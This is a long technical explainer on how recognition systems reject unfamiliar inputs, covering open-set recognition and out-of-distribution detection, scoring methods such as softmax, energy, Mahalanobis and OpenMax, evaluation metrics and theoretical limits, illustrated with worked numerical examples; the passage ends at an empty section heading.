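# Can AI systems recognize unfamiliar inputs as their domains widen?

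## What rejecting an unfamiliar input means, and what makes a domain open

A recognition system assigns an input to a category. A phone app names the dish in a photograph, and a driving system sorts the things ahead of a car into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Automatic target recognition (ATR), the military branch of the subject, finds and identifies objects such as tanks in radar or infrared data. Engineers train these systems on examples from a fixed list of categories, but the systems eventually encounter inputs that are not on the list. Rejecting an input means declaring that it belongs to none of the listed categories, so that a person or a cautious fallback can handle it before anything acts on a wrong label.

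For decades, engineers have built narrow systems that can reject unfamiliar inputs. It is less clear whether a single system can still do this when it must handle more categories, more varied conditions and a wider range of unfamiliar inputs.

### Why an unlisted object gets a wrong label

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". Suppose engineers train one on tanks, trucks and buses, then give it a picture of a combine harvester. The network computes a raw score for each of the three classes. The softmax function converts these scores into percentages by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the percentages always add up to 100%. If the harvester's raw scores are 2, 0 and 0, the classifier gives "tank" about 79%. Raw scores of −8, −10 and −10, which might well come from a picture that resembles none of the three classes,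 give the same percentage, because only the differences between the scores affect the result.

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The network gave most of the characters a high softmax score for one of the digits. An operator could reject every input that scores below a threshold, but a threshold high enough to exclude the Devanagari characters would also exclude most of the genuine digits.

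A support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep networks took over, separates dogs from frogs and birds by placing a flat boundary between the training pictures. It labels everything on one side a dog, however far from the boundary. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that the classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it can give an input unlike anything in the training data a wrong label with very high confidence.

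In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this picture into the first formal definition of open-set recognition, the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones. They call the region far from any training example "open space", and they measure the danger of labelling it like this:

open space risk = (volume of open space that gets the class label) ÷ (total volume that gets the class label)

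Both volumes lie inside some large ball around the data. With a flat boundary, the fraction approaches 1 as the ball grows, since half of all space is assigned to the class. Open-set recognition then means choosing the classifier that minimises the open space risk plus a weighted term for errors on the training data. Both terms matter, since a classifier that accepted only near-copies of its training pictures would have very little open space risk but would not be useful.

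### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The definition doesn't specify the unknown classes. Dhamija and colleagues divide all possible classes into three groups. Known classes are those the system has to identify. Known unknowns are classes the system doesn't need to identify but that its designers include in training as examples of what to reject, such as stretches of background. Unknown unknowns are everything else, and they first appear when the system is in use. Because the number of possible classes is unlimited, any collection of known unknowns covers only a small fraction of what might appear.

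In the digit experiment, when Latin letters were added to the training data as a background class, most of the Devanagari characters landed in the background region, but many still fell among the digits. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) adds a fourth group, classes for which the system has a description but no training pictures. This group matters more once a user can name classes in words.

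To test rejection, an experimenter has to choose examples of unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues admit that these "unknown" classes are really known ones that the experimenter kept out of training. A laboratory score therefore measures performance only on unknowns that someone thought to include.

### Neighbouring problems

Classifiers with a "reject option" are older than open-set recognition and differ from it. They decline an input when two known classes fit it about equally well, such as a blurred shape that could be a truck or a bus. As Geng and colleagues stress, this still assumes that the right answer is one of the known classes. The harvester need not be ambiguous in this way, since it may look much more like a tank than a bus. *Selective classification* is a more recent name for this approach, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise limits it to uncertainty within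 the training distribution.

Anomaly detection starts from a single idea of what is normal and flags departures from it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "not-hotdog detector", which has to flag steak, rice, cats and dogs but never has to tell a French hotdog from an American one. Factory inspection works this way. Open-set recognition must also sort the familiar inputs correctly.

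Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which counts as "in-distribution". It overlaps heavily with open-set recognition, and the clearest difference is in how researchers build their tests. Open-set researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest as unfamiliar inputs, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and take unfamiliar inputs from others. OOD work also allows training on extra examples of outliers, which open-set work discourages. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that a method that does well on one tends to do well on the other.

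The choice of test still matters, because a foreign dataset can differ from the training data in two ways at once. It can contain new kinds of object (semantic shift) and show known kinds under new conditions (covariate shift), such as a sketch of a dog when the training data contains photographs. A detector that separates the two datasets may be relying on differences in camera, cropping or lighting, in which case its score says little about how well it recognizes new kinds of object.

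Vision-language models, which compare pictures with text, have changed the meaning of "unknown" again. The best-known of them, CLIP, was trained on so many captioned pictures that few everyday objects are new to it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore define an unknown input for such a model as one that fits none of the class names the user supplies. CLIP's training data may include thousands of harvesters, but the model should still reject a harvester if the user's list is "tank, truck, bus". For both older and newer systems, an unknown class is one that appears in use but is missing from the system's set of classes, whether that set was fixed in training or listed by the user.

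### Thresholds, false alarms and the usual measures

Nearly every rejection method computes one number for each input, the rejection score, and compares it with a threshold. The methods differ in how they compute the score. Some scores are higher for familiar inputs and others for unfamiliar ones. In the example here, familiar inputs score higher.

In an invented example, a system gives 20 pictures of known vehicles these scores: 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 86, 85, 83, 81, 79, 76, 72, 68, 61 and 40. Five pictures of unknown objects score 89, 70, 55, 35 and 20. The system accepts any picture that scores at or above a threshold.

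| Threshold | Known inputs accepted (of 20) | Unknown inputs accepted (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 2 |
| 75 | 16 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

Keeping out every stranger costs more than half of the genuine vehicles, which is the digit problem again in miniature.

An unknown input that the system accepts as known is a false positive. People in target recognition call it a false alarm, because the system reports a target when the object is really a rock or a tractor. The term can mislead readers from other fields. In a factory, the alarm means that something looks abnormal, so a false alarm is a good part that the system flagged.

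FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, so lower is better. Here 95% of the 20 known inputs is 19, which puts the threshold at 60. Two of the five unknown inputs pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. With 20 known and 5 unknown pictures, there are 100 pairs. Nine known vehicles score higher than the unknown object at 89, and 17, 19, 20 and 20 score higher than the other four. The known picture therefore scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

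Neither measure accounts for whether the system labels an accepted vehicle correctly, so a system could accept every tank and label it a bus without lowering its score. Dhamija and colleagues therefore proposed plotting the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs it accepts. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) recommend reading such results at low false-positive rates, which are the settings that matter to safety-critical users.

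### Three ways for a domain to widen

The list of known classes can grow, for example from three types of vehicle to three hundred. An unfamiliar input is then more likely to resemble a known class. But some previously unfamiliar inputs also become known, which leaves fewer to reject.

Conditions can become more varied while the classes stay the same, as when the tanks now appear in snow, at dusk, under netting or from above. This is covariate shift, and the model should usually keep accepting such inputs because they still belong to classes it knows. But a score that reacts to anything unusual will also react to snow. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between tolerating changed conditions and detecting them, and they propose a new accuracy measure that accounts for it. The right balance depends on the task. In medical imaging, for example, Yang and colleagues note that designers may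 want a model to refuse any image that deviates from its training data, even if it shows a familiar disease.

Finally, the unknown inputs can change, in kind or in number. Researchers separate near unknowns, which closely resemble known classes, from far unknowns, which don't. For a food classifier, a selfie is a far unknown, and a regional dumpling it has no class for is a near one. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives the conventional examples for a system trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The near unknowns are photographs of other classes of objects, and the far unknowns include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The share of inputs that are unknown can also rise without any new kind appearing, and that share affects how far anyone can trust the system when it accepts an input.

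Moving a system from the test range to the field tends to involve all of these changes at once. Experiments often mix them too, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

### Openness, and what the number leaves out

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a single figure for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes) )

Training classes are those in the training data, target classes are those the system must identify, and test classes are all those in the test, known or not. A common exercise trains a system on 6 of the 10 digits and tests it on all 10. Openness is then 1 − √(12 ÷ 16), about 13%. Training on 20 classes and testing on 200 gives 1 − √(40 ÷ 220), about 57%. A completely closed problem has an openness of 0%. The square root is meant to make openness rise gradually, and its inventors expected almost any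 unconstrained real-world problem to approach 100%. *C2AE* (2019) reached 93% in face recognition, using 12 known people and up to 5,705 strangers.

The formula can give a negative openness. Geng and colleagues describe a system that trains on 10 classes, has to identify only 3 of them, and meets 15 in testing, which gives an openness of about −5%. They fix this by replacing the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which changes nothing in the usual case where the two are equal. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) uses a simpler ratio, unseen classes over all classes. The two worked examples score 40% and 90% on that scale, so an openness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

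A more serious problem is that openness depends only on the proportions of class counts. Fifteen known classes with 15 unknown ones give 18%, and so do a thousand with a thousand. If engineers extend the system that knew 20 of 200 classes until it knows 100 of them, openness falls from 57% to 18%, although the system now has to distinguish five times as many classes. Openness also doesn't account for conditions such as snow and dusk, or for the share of inputs that are unknown. Experimenters have to set that share separately, and in the face test they assumed that the probability of meeting a stranger was half the openness.

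Openness also doesn't account for how closely the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones, and the effect is visible in test results. Miller and colleagues list the openness of the standard image tests, and Wang and colleagues report how well an ordinary classifier does on the same tests when its top softmax percentage is used as the score.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
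|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% | 0.938 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 0.798 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% | 0.902 |

AUROC rises twice as openness increases down the table, so openness does not track difficulty in these tests. This is probably because the known classes in both CIFAR+ tests are vehicles and the unknown ones are animals, while TinyImageNet contains closely related classes, including several breeds of dog. TinyImageNet also has more known classes, so we can't tell from the table how much of its difficulty comes from the resemblance between classes.

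*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) held openness constant by pairing the same 1,000 known classes with two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. One set was easy and the other hard, based on how close in meaning the unknown classes were to the known ones. The choice of unknown classes affected performance far more than one would expect from openness.

Counting classes has some value. In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022), a plain classifier's accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of unknown classes rose from 15 to 85 within one dataset, with the number of known classes held at 15. But if each added class brings its own test pictures, unknown pictures also make up more of the test, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

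### What has to survive the move

Rejection keeps working in a wider domain only if known inputs still score as more familiar than unknown ones. In the example with 20 vehicles, replacing the five unknowns with near unknowns that score 89, 87, 82, 74 and 70 lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.65. The old threshold of 60 accepts all five, and moving it doesn't help much because their scores now fall in the middle of the vehicles' scores.

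The threshold also has to keep working, and it can fail even when the ranking doesn't change. Suppose the original 25 pictures are taken again at dusk and every score falls by 20 points. The order is the same, so AUROC is still 0.85, but a threshold of 60 now accepts only 14 of the 20 vehicles instead of 19. A published AUROC doesn't show this. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) makes the related criticism that AUROC doesn't help in choosing a threshold, although a system in operation has exactly one.

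Researchers disagree about how to test for this. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, favour operational open-set accuracy, which requires the experimenter to fix the threshold in advance, as an engineer must before deployment. *SmoothOperator* (2026) instead reports accuracy at a false-positive rate of 5%, because estimating the operational threshold takes a surrogate set of unknowns, often from a different dataset. This avoids a questionable guess about what the unknowns will look like, but an engineer could not set the threshold this way before deployment, since finding one that admits exactly 5% of the unknowns requires having those unknowns. FPR95 is a little more realistic because its threshold depends only on known inputs, though it holds only for the conditions under which those inputs were collected.

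The third requirement is a workload that people or fallback systems can handle. Suppose 10,000 known vehicles pass the camera each day. In daylight, the threshold of 60 rejects 5% of them, so a human checker must review 500 pictures even if no unfamiliar vehicle appears. At a minute each, that is a long shift for one person. At the dusk rate of 30%, there are 3,000 pictures to review, which takes six people. Some of these rejections are useful, because, as Rabinowitz and colleagues note, it is often better to reject a known input that the classifier would have mislabelled. Still, a checker with six times the usual number of pictures will either fall behind or start approving them without proper review. Lowering the threshold would reduce the workload but let in more unfamiliar vehicles. Rejections are even harder to manage in a car that hands control back to its driver, since each one requires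 the driver's immediate attention.

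## How systems compute a rejection score

The method of computing a rejection score that needs the least computation reuses numbers that a classifier already produces. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples, test whether it could plausibly belong to a class, or change the training so that unfamiliar inputs stand out. All of these methods depend on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

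### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Engineers call the raw scores that a network computes for its classes *logits*. Three common rejection scores come straight from them, and for all three a higher value means a more familiar input:

maximum softmax probability = e^(largest logit) ÷ (sum of e^logit over all classes)

maximum logit = the largest logit

energy score = log(sum of e^logit over all classes)

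*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the softmax version of the score as a simple standard for later methods to beat. The score works to the extent that classifiers are more confident about the kinds of input they were trained on. According to the paper, the percentage is misleading when read on its own. It is therefore more useful for ranking inputs than as a literal probability.

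The earlier classifier for tanks, trucks and buses gives one picture logits of 2, 0 and 0. In the second row of this table, each of those logits is 10 lower. The third row is for a picture that fits two classes equally well.

| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 2 | 2.24 |
| −8, −10, −10 | 0.79 | −8 | −7.76 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 2 | 2.76 |

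Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the softmax score unchanged but lowers the maximum logit and the energy score by 10. If a weak response to every class is a sign of an unfamiliar object, only those two scores can detect it.

The three scores are closely related, as Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out. The logarithm of the softmax score equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, which in the first row is 2 − 2.24 = −0.24. Familiar inputs tend to raise both terms, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of that dataset's own pictures a softmax score of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (In their notation energy has the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy.)

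The third row of the table shows a different weakness of softmax. The picture could be a tank or a truck, and the softmax score falls to 0.47 although both classes have high logits. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them look alike, and a familiar dog can get a low softmax score because the network splits its probability among several breeds. This split doesn't lower the maximum logit, which is why Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using it as the score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

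Liu and colleagues argue that training makes the overall level of the logits informative about familiarity. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and because the largest logit dominates the energy score, the score tends to rise for known inputs. They also describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training data. However, the standard training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding 10 to every logit for a picture leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. If known inputs end up at a higher level, that is a by-product of how networks learn, and experiments have to establish whether it holds for a given network and domain.

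New detectors still build on these scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues add some of the other high logits to the largest one and choose how many to use for each network. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on the maximum logit and on a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature. It reports that this softmax score generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit does, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues found. Which score is better therefore seems to depend on the model.

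### Distance from the training examples

Just before a network computes its logits, it represents the input as a list of numbers called features. Pictures of the same class usually have similar features, so each class forms a cluster. A distance-based method measures how far a new input's features are from these clusters.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the shape of the clouds into account. An engineer runs the training pictures through the network, averages the features of each class to get its centre μ, and computes the covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. If f(x) is the list of features for a new input x, then

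score(x) = − min over classes of (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The expression after the minimum is the squared distance to one class, and the minus sign makes familiar inputs score higher. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, and the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. An input 3 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 3² ÷ 9 = 1. An input 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 3² ÷ 1 = 9, which is larger because known inputs rarely fall that far from the centre in that direction.

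This formula assumes that every class forms an ellipsoidal cloud of the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score, one of the alternatives listed in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), avoids that assumption by using the distance to the k-th closest training example. However, the system must store training features and search them for each new input.

Both methods also assume that unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training a network only to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either of them from a dog, so a dog's features may resemble a truck's. Adding known classes could help, because the network has to learn more features and some of them may set dogs apart, but it could also hurt, because there are more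 clusters that a dog's features could fall into.

### Modelling the edge of a class

A distance is only useful with a cutoff, and the typical members of a class reveal little about where its edge lies. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods, offers a way to model the edge. Under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values in a large sample follow one of a few known distributions, whatever the shape of the rest of the data. For values with a limit, the relevant one is the Weibull distribution. Its cumulative form gives the probability that an extreme value is no larger than d:

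F(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ) ÷ λ)^κ)

Here τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. Engineers fit all three to the most extreme training examples only.

Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine in 2014. *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (Bapst, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. The method begins with a one-class machine, which trains only on pictures of the target and draws a closed boundary around them. A Weibull curve fitted to this machine's scores gives the probability that a new input matches the target. An indicator is 0 if this probability is below a small threshold and 1 otherwise. The threshold is deliberately lenient because a second machine does the finer sorting.

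The second machine trains on targets and known non-targets. Two more Weibull curves, fitted to the lowest target scores and the highest non-target scores, give the probability that the input is a target and the probability that it isn't a non-target. The final score is

score = P(target) × P(not a non-target) × indicator

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and an indicator of 1, the score is 0.72. An input far from all the training targets scores 0 regardless of the second machine's output. This removes the unlimited region that an ordinary support vector machine assigns to each class.

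#### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the same idea to deep networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step and adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network. It uses the whole list of logits for a picture, which they call its activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for hammerheads, but also fairly high ones for great white sharks and whales, and low ones for baseballs. OpenMax checks whether a new picture matches the usual pattern for its leading classes. An engineer prepares it in two steps:

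1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from the average, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

The system then processes each new input as follows:

3. Pick the classes with the highest activations, 10 in their experiments. For each one, compute the distance to the class average and use the Weibull curve to convert it to the probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
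4. Remove a fraction of each of these activations. The fraction is the outlier probability times a factor that declines with rank, from 0.9 for the leading class to 0 for the tenth.
5. Add up the amounts removed and make the total the activation of the unknown class.
6. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. Reject the input if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

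Suppose a classifier trained on tanks, trucks and buses is given an image of a combine harvester, and its activations are 8 for tank, 3 for truck and 1 for bus. Softmax would give "tank" 99%. OpenMax first multiplies each class's outlier probability by a factor based on the class's rank. With only three classes, the factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the outlier probabilities are 0.9 for tank and 0.6 for truck, OpenMax removes 60% of the tank activation and 20% of the truck activation. That leaves 3.2, 2.4 and 1, and the unknown class gets the amount removed, 4.8 + 0.6 = 5.4. After softmax, "unknown" has 85% and "tank" 9%.

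OpenMax can catch some artificial images designed to produce a high score for one class, because they usually don't reproduce that class's pattern of scores across the others. An unlisted species of shark is harder to catch, since its pattern may closely match that of a listed one. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this, and it is one reason they keep the threshold on the winning probability in step 6. They also suggest using a sample of unknown images to choose the settings. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made the system reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

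Engineers have since adapted the method to other sensors. For example, *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* modifies it for radar images of targets.

### Testing an input against a template

Softmax compares the known classes with one another, whereas a statistical test can consider one class at a time and calculate how unusual the input would be if it belonged to that class. Katherine Simonson of Sandia National Laboratories developed such a test for target recognition in her 1998 paper *Probabilistic fusion of ATR results*. The test combines several pieces of evidence, such as the outputs of different sensors or many measurements from one image.

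Bapst and colleagues used it to recognize aircraft from above. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and recorded the strength of the edges in nine directions in each cell, which gave 576 features. From the training pictures of one aircraft, they computed the average of each feature and each picture's deviation from it. They fitted a probability distribution to these deviations, choosing the best match among four standard types. The fitted distributions make up the aircraft's template.

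For a new picture, let Fᵢ be the share of genuine targets that the template expects to deviate less than this picture does on feature i. A value of 0.99 means that only 1% of genuine targets would deviate more. The *probabilistic fusion* statistic adds up the evidence from all N features:

S = sum over features of −log(1 − Fᵢ)

If the picture shows the target and the features are independent, S follows a gamma distribution with shape N and rate 1. The system can then compute a p-value, the probability that a picture of the target would have an S at least this large, and reject the picture if the p-value is too low.

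A picture with F values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on three features has an S of 4.6 and a p-value of 0.16, which is quite ordinary for a target. A picture with values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 has an S of 11.5 and a p-value of 0.0008.

But features from the same image are rarely independent. If two of them measure nearly the same edge, the formula counts one oddity twice. Simonson's correction adds up the correlations between every feature and every other one to get a total, C, then changes the shape of the gamma distribution to N² ÷ (N + C) and its rate to N ÷ (N + C). If each pair of features in the example has a correlation of 0.5, then C is 3, and the p-value of the second picture rises more than tenfold, from 0.0008 to 0.009.

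In 2017, *A statistical approach to combining multisource information in one-class classifiers* presented the method as Fisher's technique for combining p-values, modified to handle dependent sources. A later Sandia system, which West, Redman and colleagues described in *Robust Terrain Classification of High Spatial Resolution Remote Sensing Data*, measures the Mahalanobis distance from the class centre for each selected pair of features. An operator can trace any rejection to the features that caused it, which is difficult with a deep network's logits.

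The p-value also makes the threshold easy to interpret. If the template describes the target correctly, genuine targets have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects 5% of them. The engineer can set the threshold without examples of other objects. But the template has to match the real target under field conditions, which Bapst and colleagues found hard to achieve with templates made from computer models of aircraft.

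West, LaBruyere and colleagues note in *Polarimetric SAR Image Terrain Classification* that classifiers that model one class at a time can also gain or lose a class without retraining the rest. But the system labels an input unknown only if every template rejects it, so each template added for a new class gives an unfamiliar object another chance of being accepted. If each template wrongly accepted 1% of unfamiliar objects, independently of the others, 10 templates would accept about 10% and 100 would accept about 63%. Real templates for similar vehicles would overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

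### Training on examples of something else

All the methods so far, apart from the second stage of the Weibull-calibrated machine, compute their scores from models of the known classes. Another approach is to collect examples from outside those classes and train the network to treat them differently.

The most direct method adds an output for "other". The network learns this class the same way it learns the known ones, and the probability it assigns to "other" is the rejection score, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar input. However, the digit experiment with Latin letters showed that some unfamiliar inputs are still assigned to known classes.

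*Outlier exposure* keeps the original outputs and trains the network to be undecided about the outliers. For a network with K classes, the loss is

loss = average over known inputs of −log p(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) × (sum over classes of log p(class))

The number λ weights the outlier term, which is smallest when the network gives every class equal probability. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 79%, 11% and 11% adds about 1.57 before weighting, and one with a third each adds 1.10. Once the network is trained, a low maximum softmax probability marks an input as unfamiliar. The method assumes that the network will also spread its probabilities evenly on outliers it has never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the method appealing because large, varied collections of outliers are often easy to obtain.

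Equal logits give equal probabilities, whatever their level. Logits of 0, 0 and 0 satisfy the outlier term perfectly, and so do 50, 50 and 50, although the second set would count as very familiar under the maximum logit or the energy score. Liu and colleagues therefore train on the energy score itself. Their loss penalises known inputs whose score falls below one margin and outliers whose score rises above another, lower one. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, after removing the pictures that appear in those two datasets.

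The *objectosphere loss*, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced along with their digit experiment, acts on the features. It starts with a loss that, like outlier exposure, trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities. It then adds a penalty based on the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

- for a known input, (ξ − length)² if the length is below the margin ξ, and otherwise 0
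- for an outlier, length²

With a margin of 50, a feature vector of length 30 adds 400 to the loss before weighting if the input is known, and 900 if it is an outlier. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of known inputs and shrinks those of outliers towards zero, where the features give the final layer no evidence for any class. After training, the system uses the vector's length as the rejection score.

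In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory use this loss for radar images. They train on ten types of target and three types of confuser, and keep other confusers for testing. Several networks process each image, and the system accepts or rejects it based on the average length of the networks' feature vectors.

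### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns what the training inputs look like without having to sort them into classes. Some of these models assign every possible input a probability density p(x), and the system rejects inputs whose rejection score, log p(x), is low. A normalising flow, for instance, is a reversible network that converts images into simple random noise. It computes an image's density by multiplying the density of the image's noise by the factor by which the network expands or shrinks the space around that image.

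Liu and colleagues call density a natural choice, since an unfamiliar input should be unlikely given the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses a simple version of the same idea. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread, the log density within a class is a constant minus half the squared distance.

But an input can have a high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, because each head is more probable than a tail. In practice a run has about 600 heads, and nobody would ever see the all-heads sequence. A system that uses a likelihood threshold would still rate that sequence as the most familiar. The same problem can arise with images because they have thousands of pixels, and researchers have found generative models that give unfamiliar images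 higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

### What each method needs to know about the unknowns

| Method | Examples of unfamiliar inputs needed | Main assumption about unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | The network is less sure which class they belong to |
| Maximum logit, energy | None | They produce weaker responses |
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | None | Their features lie far from those of the known classes |
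| Weibull-calibrated support vector machine | Non-targets for its second stage | They fall outside the target's boundary or resemble the non-targets |
| OpenMax | A sample for choosing settings | Their pattern of activations is unusual for the leading classes |
| Probabilistic fusion | None | They deviate from the template on the chosen features |
| Extra class, outlier exposure, objectosphere | Many, during training | They resemble the training outliers in some useful way |
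| Generative likelihood | None | They have a lower density |

"None" in the table refers only to computing the score. Developers still have to choose a temperature, a number of neighbours or a set of features, and they often pick whichever works best on some unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that most earlier studies tuned their detectors on a type of anomaly that also appeared in the test. For the Mahalanobis distance, Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images were worse for detecting others.

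## What can and cannot be proved about rejection

Theorists have proved that it is usually impossible to build a detector that works for every unfamiliar input without assuming anything about those inputs. They have also identified assumptions that would be enough.

### Limiting the region that gets a label

Open space risk is the share of the region a classifier labels "dog" that lies far from any training example. A linear classifier labels half of all space "dog", so its open space risk approaches 1. Scheirer and colleagues use the principle of indifference to justify measuring this risk by volume. Far from the data, there is no reason to prefer one label to another, so they treat all labels as equally likely.

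Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and labels only the slab between them. Suppose the dog pictures have three features and fill a ball of radius 1 (volume about 4). Inside a larger ball of radius 10, the original half-space takes up a volume of about 2,090, and a slab 2 units thick takes up about 620. The slab is much smaller, but over 99% of it is still open space, and that share approaches 100% as the larger ball grows. As *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) notes, the slab still covers an infinite region.

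*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a stricter approach, which draws a ball of fixed radius around every training example and counts everything outside the balls as open space. The Weibull-calibrated support vector machine builds on this idea. A system that rejects everything outside the balls has no open space risk, and it can't give a confident label to an input unlike anything in its training data.

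However, a bound on volume doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the system accepts. If the balls filled 1% of the space and unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly, the system would accept 1% of them. With the same balls, it would accept 30% if 30% of the unfamiliar inputs were similar vehicles that fell inside them. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) credit open-set algorithms with provably bounding the risk from unknown classes but judge them insufficient, especially for deep networks.

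Deep networks add a difficulty because they first convert pictures into features. A picture far from all the training pictures can have features close to theirs, so a small ball of features may correspond to a very wide range of pictures. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) points out that the assumption behind the ball-shaped regions holds for only a few shallow models. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, settle for an indirect bound. They train a network to keep known inputs at least a set margin away from sample unknowns. The training can enforce this margin only for the samples it uses, and in their experiments the sample unknowns came from half of the unknown classes.

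Any bound on the share of unfamiliar inputs that a system accepts requires an assumption about where those inputs fall. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) assumes that their feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, and derives a bound that shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. With 100 features, a random direction has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying within 60 degrees of a given class's direction, and with 1,000 classes the chance of lying that close to any of them is still below one in a thousand. But nothing about training a network on vehicles makes the feature vectors of harvesters point in random directions.

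### What it would mean to learn rejection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe each possible world by a distribution of known inputs with their labels, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share of test inputs that are unknown. The learning algorithm must use examples of known inputs alone to choose a rule that labels known inputs correctly and rejects unknown ones.

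Rejection is *learnable* for a collection of worlds if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. A single guaranteed rate of approach must hold in every world in the collection. The available rules might be all the classifiers that a network of a given size can represent.

Under this definition, an algorithm that succeeds for a large collection of worlds also succeeds for any smaller collection inside it. Widening a domain to allow new kinds of unknown input adds worlds, so it can make the guarantee harder to achieve but never easier.

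### Two worlds with the same training data

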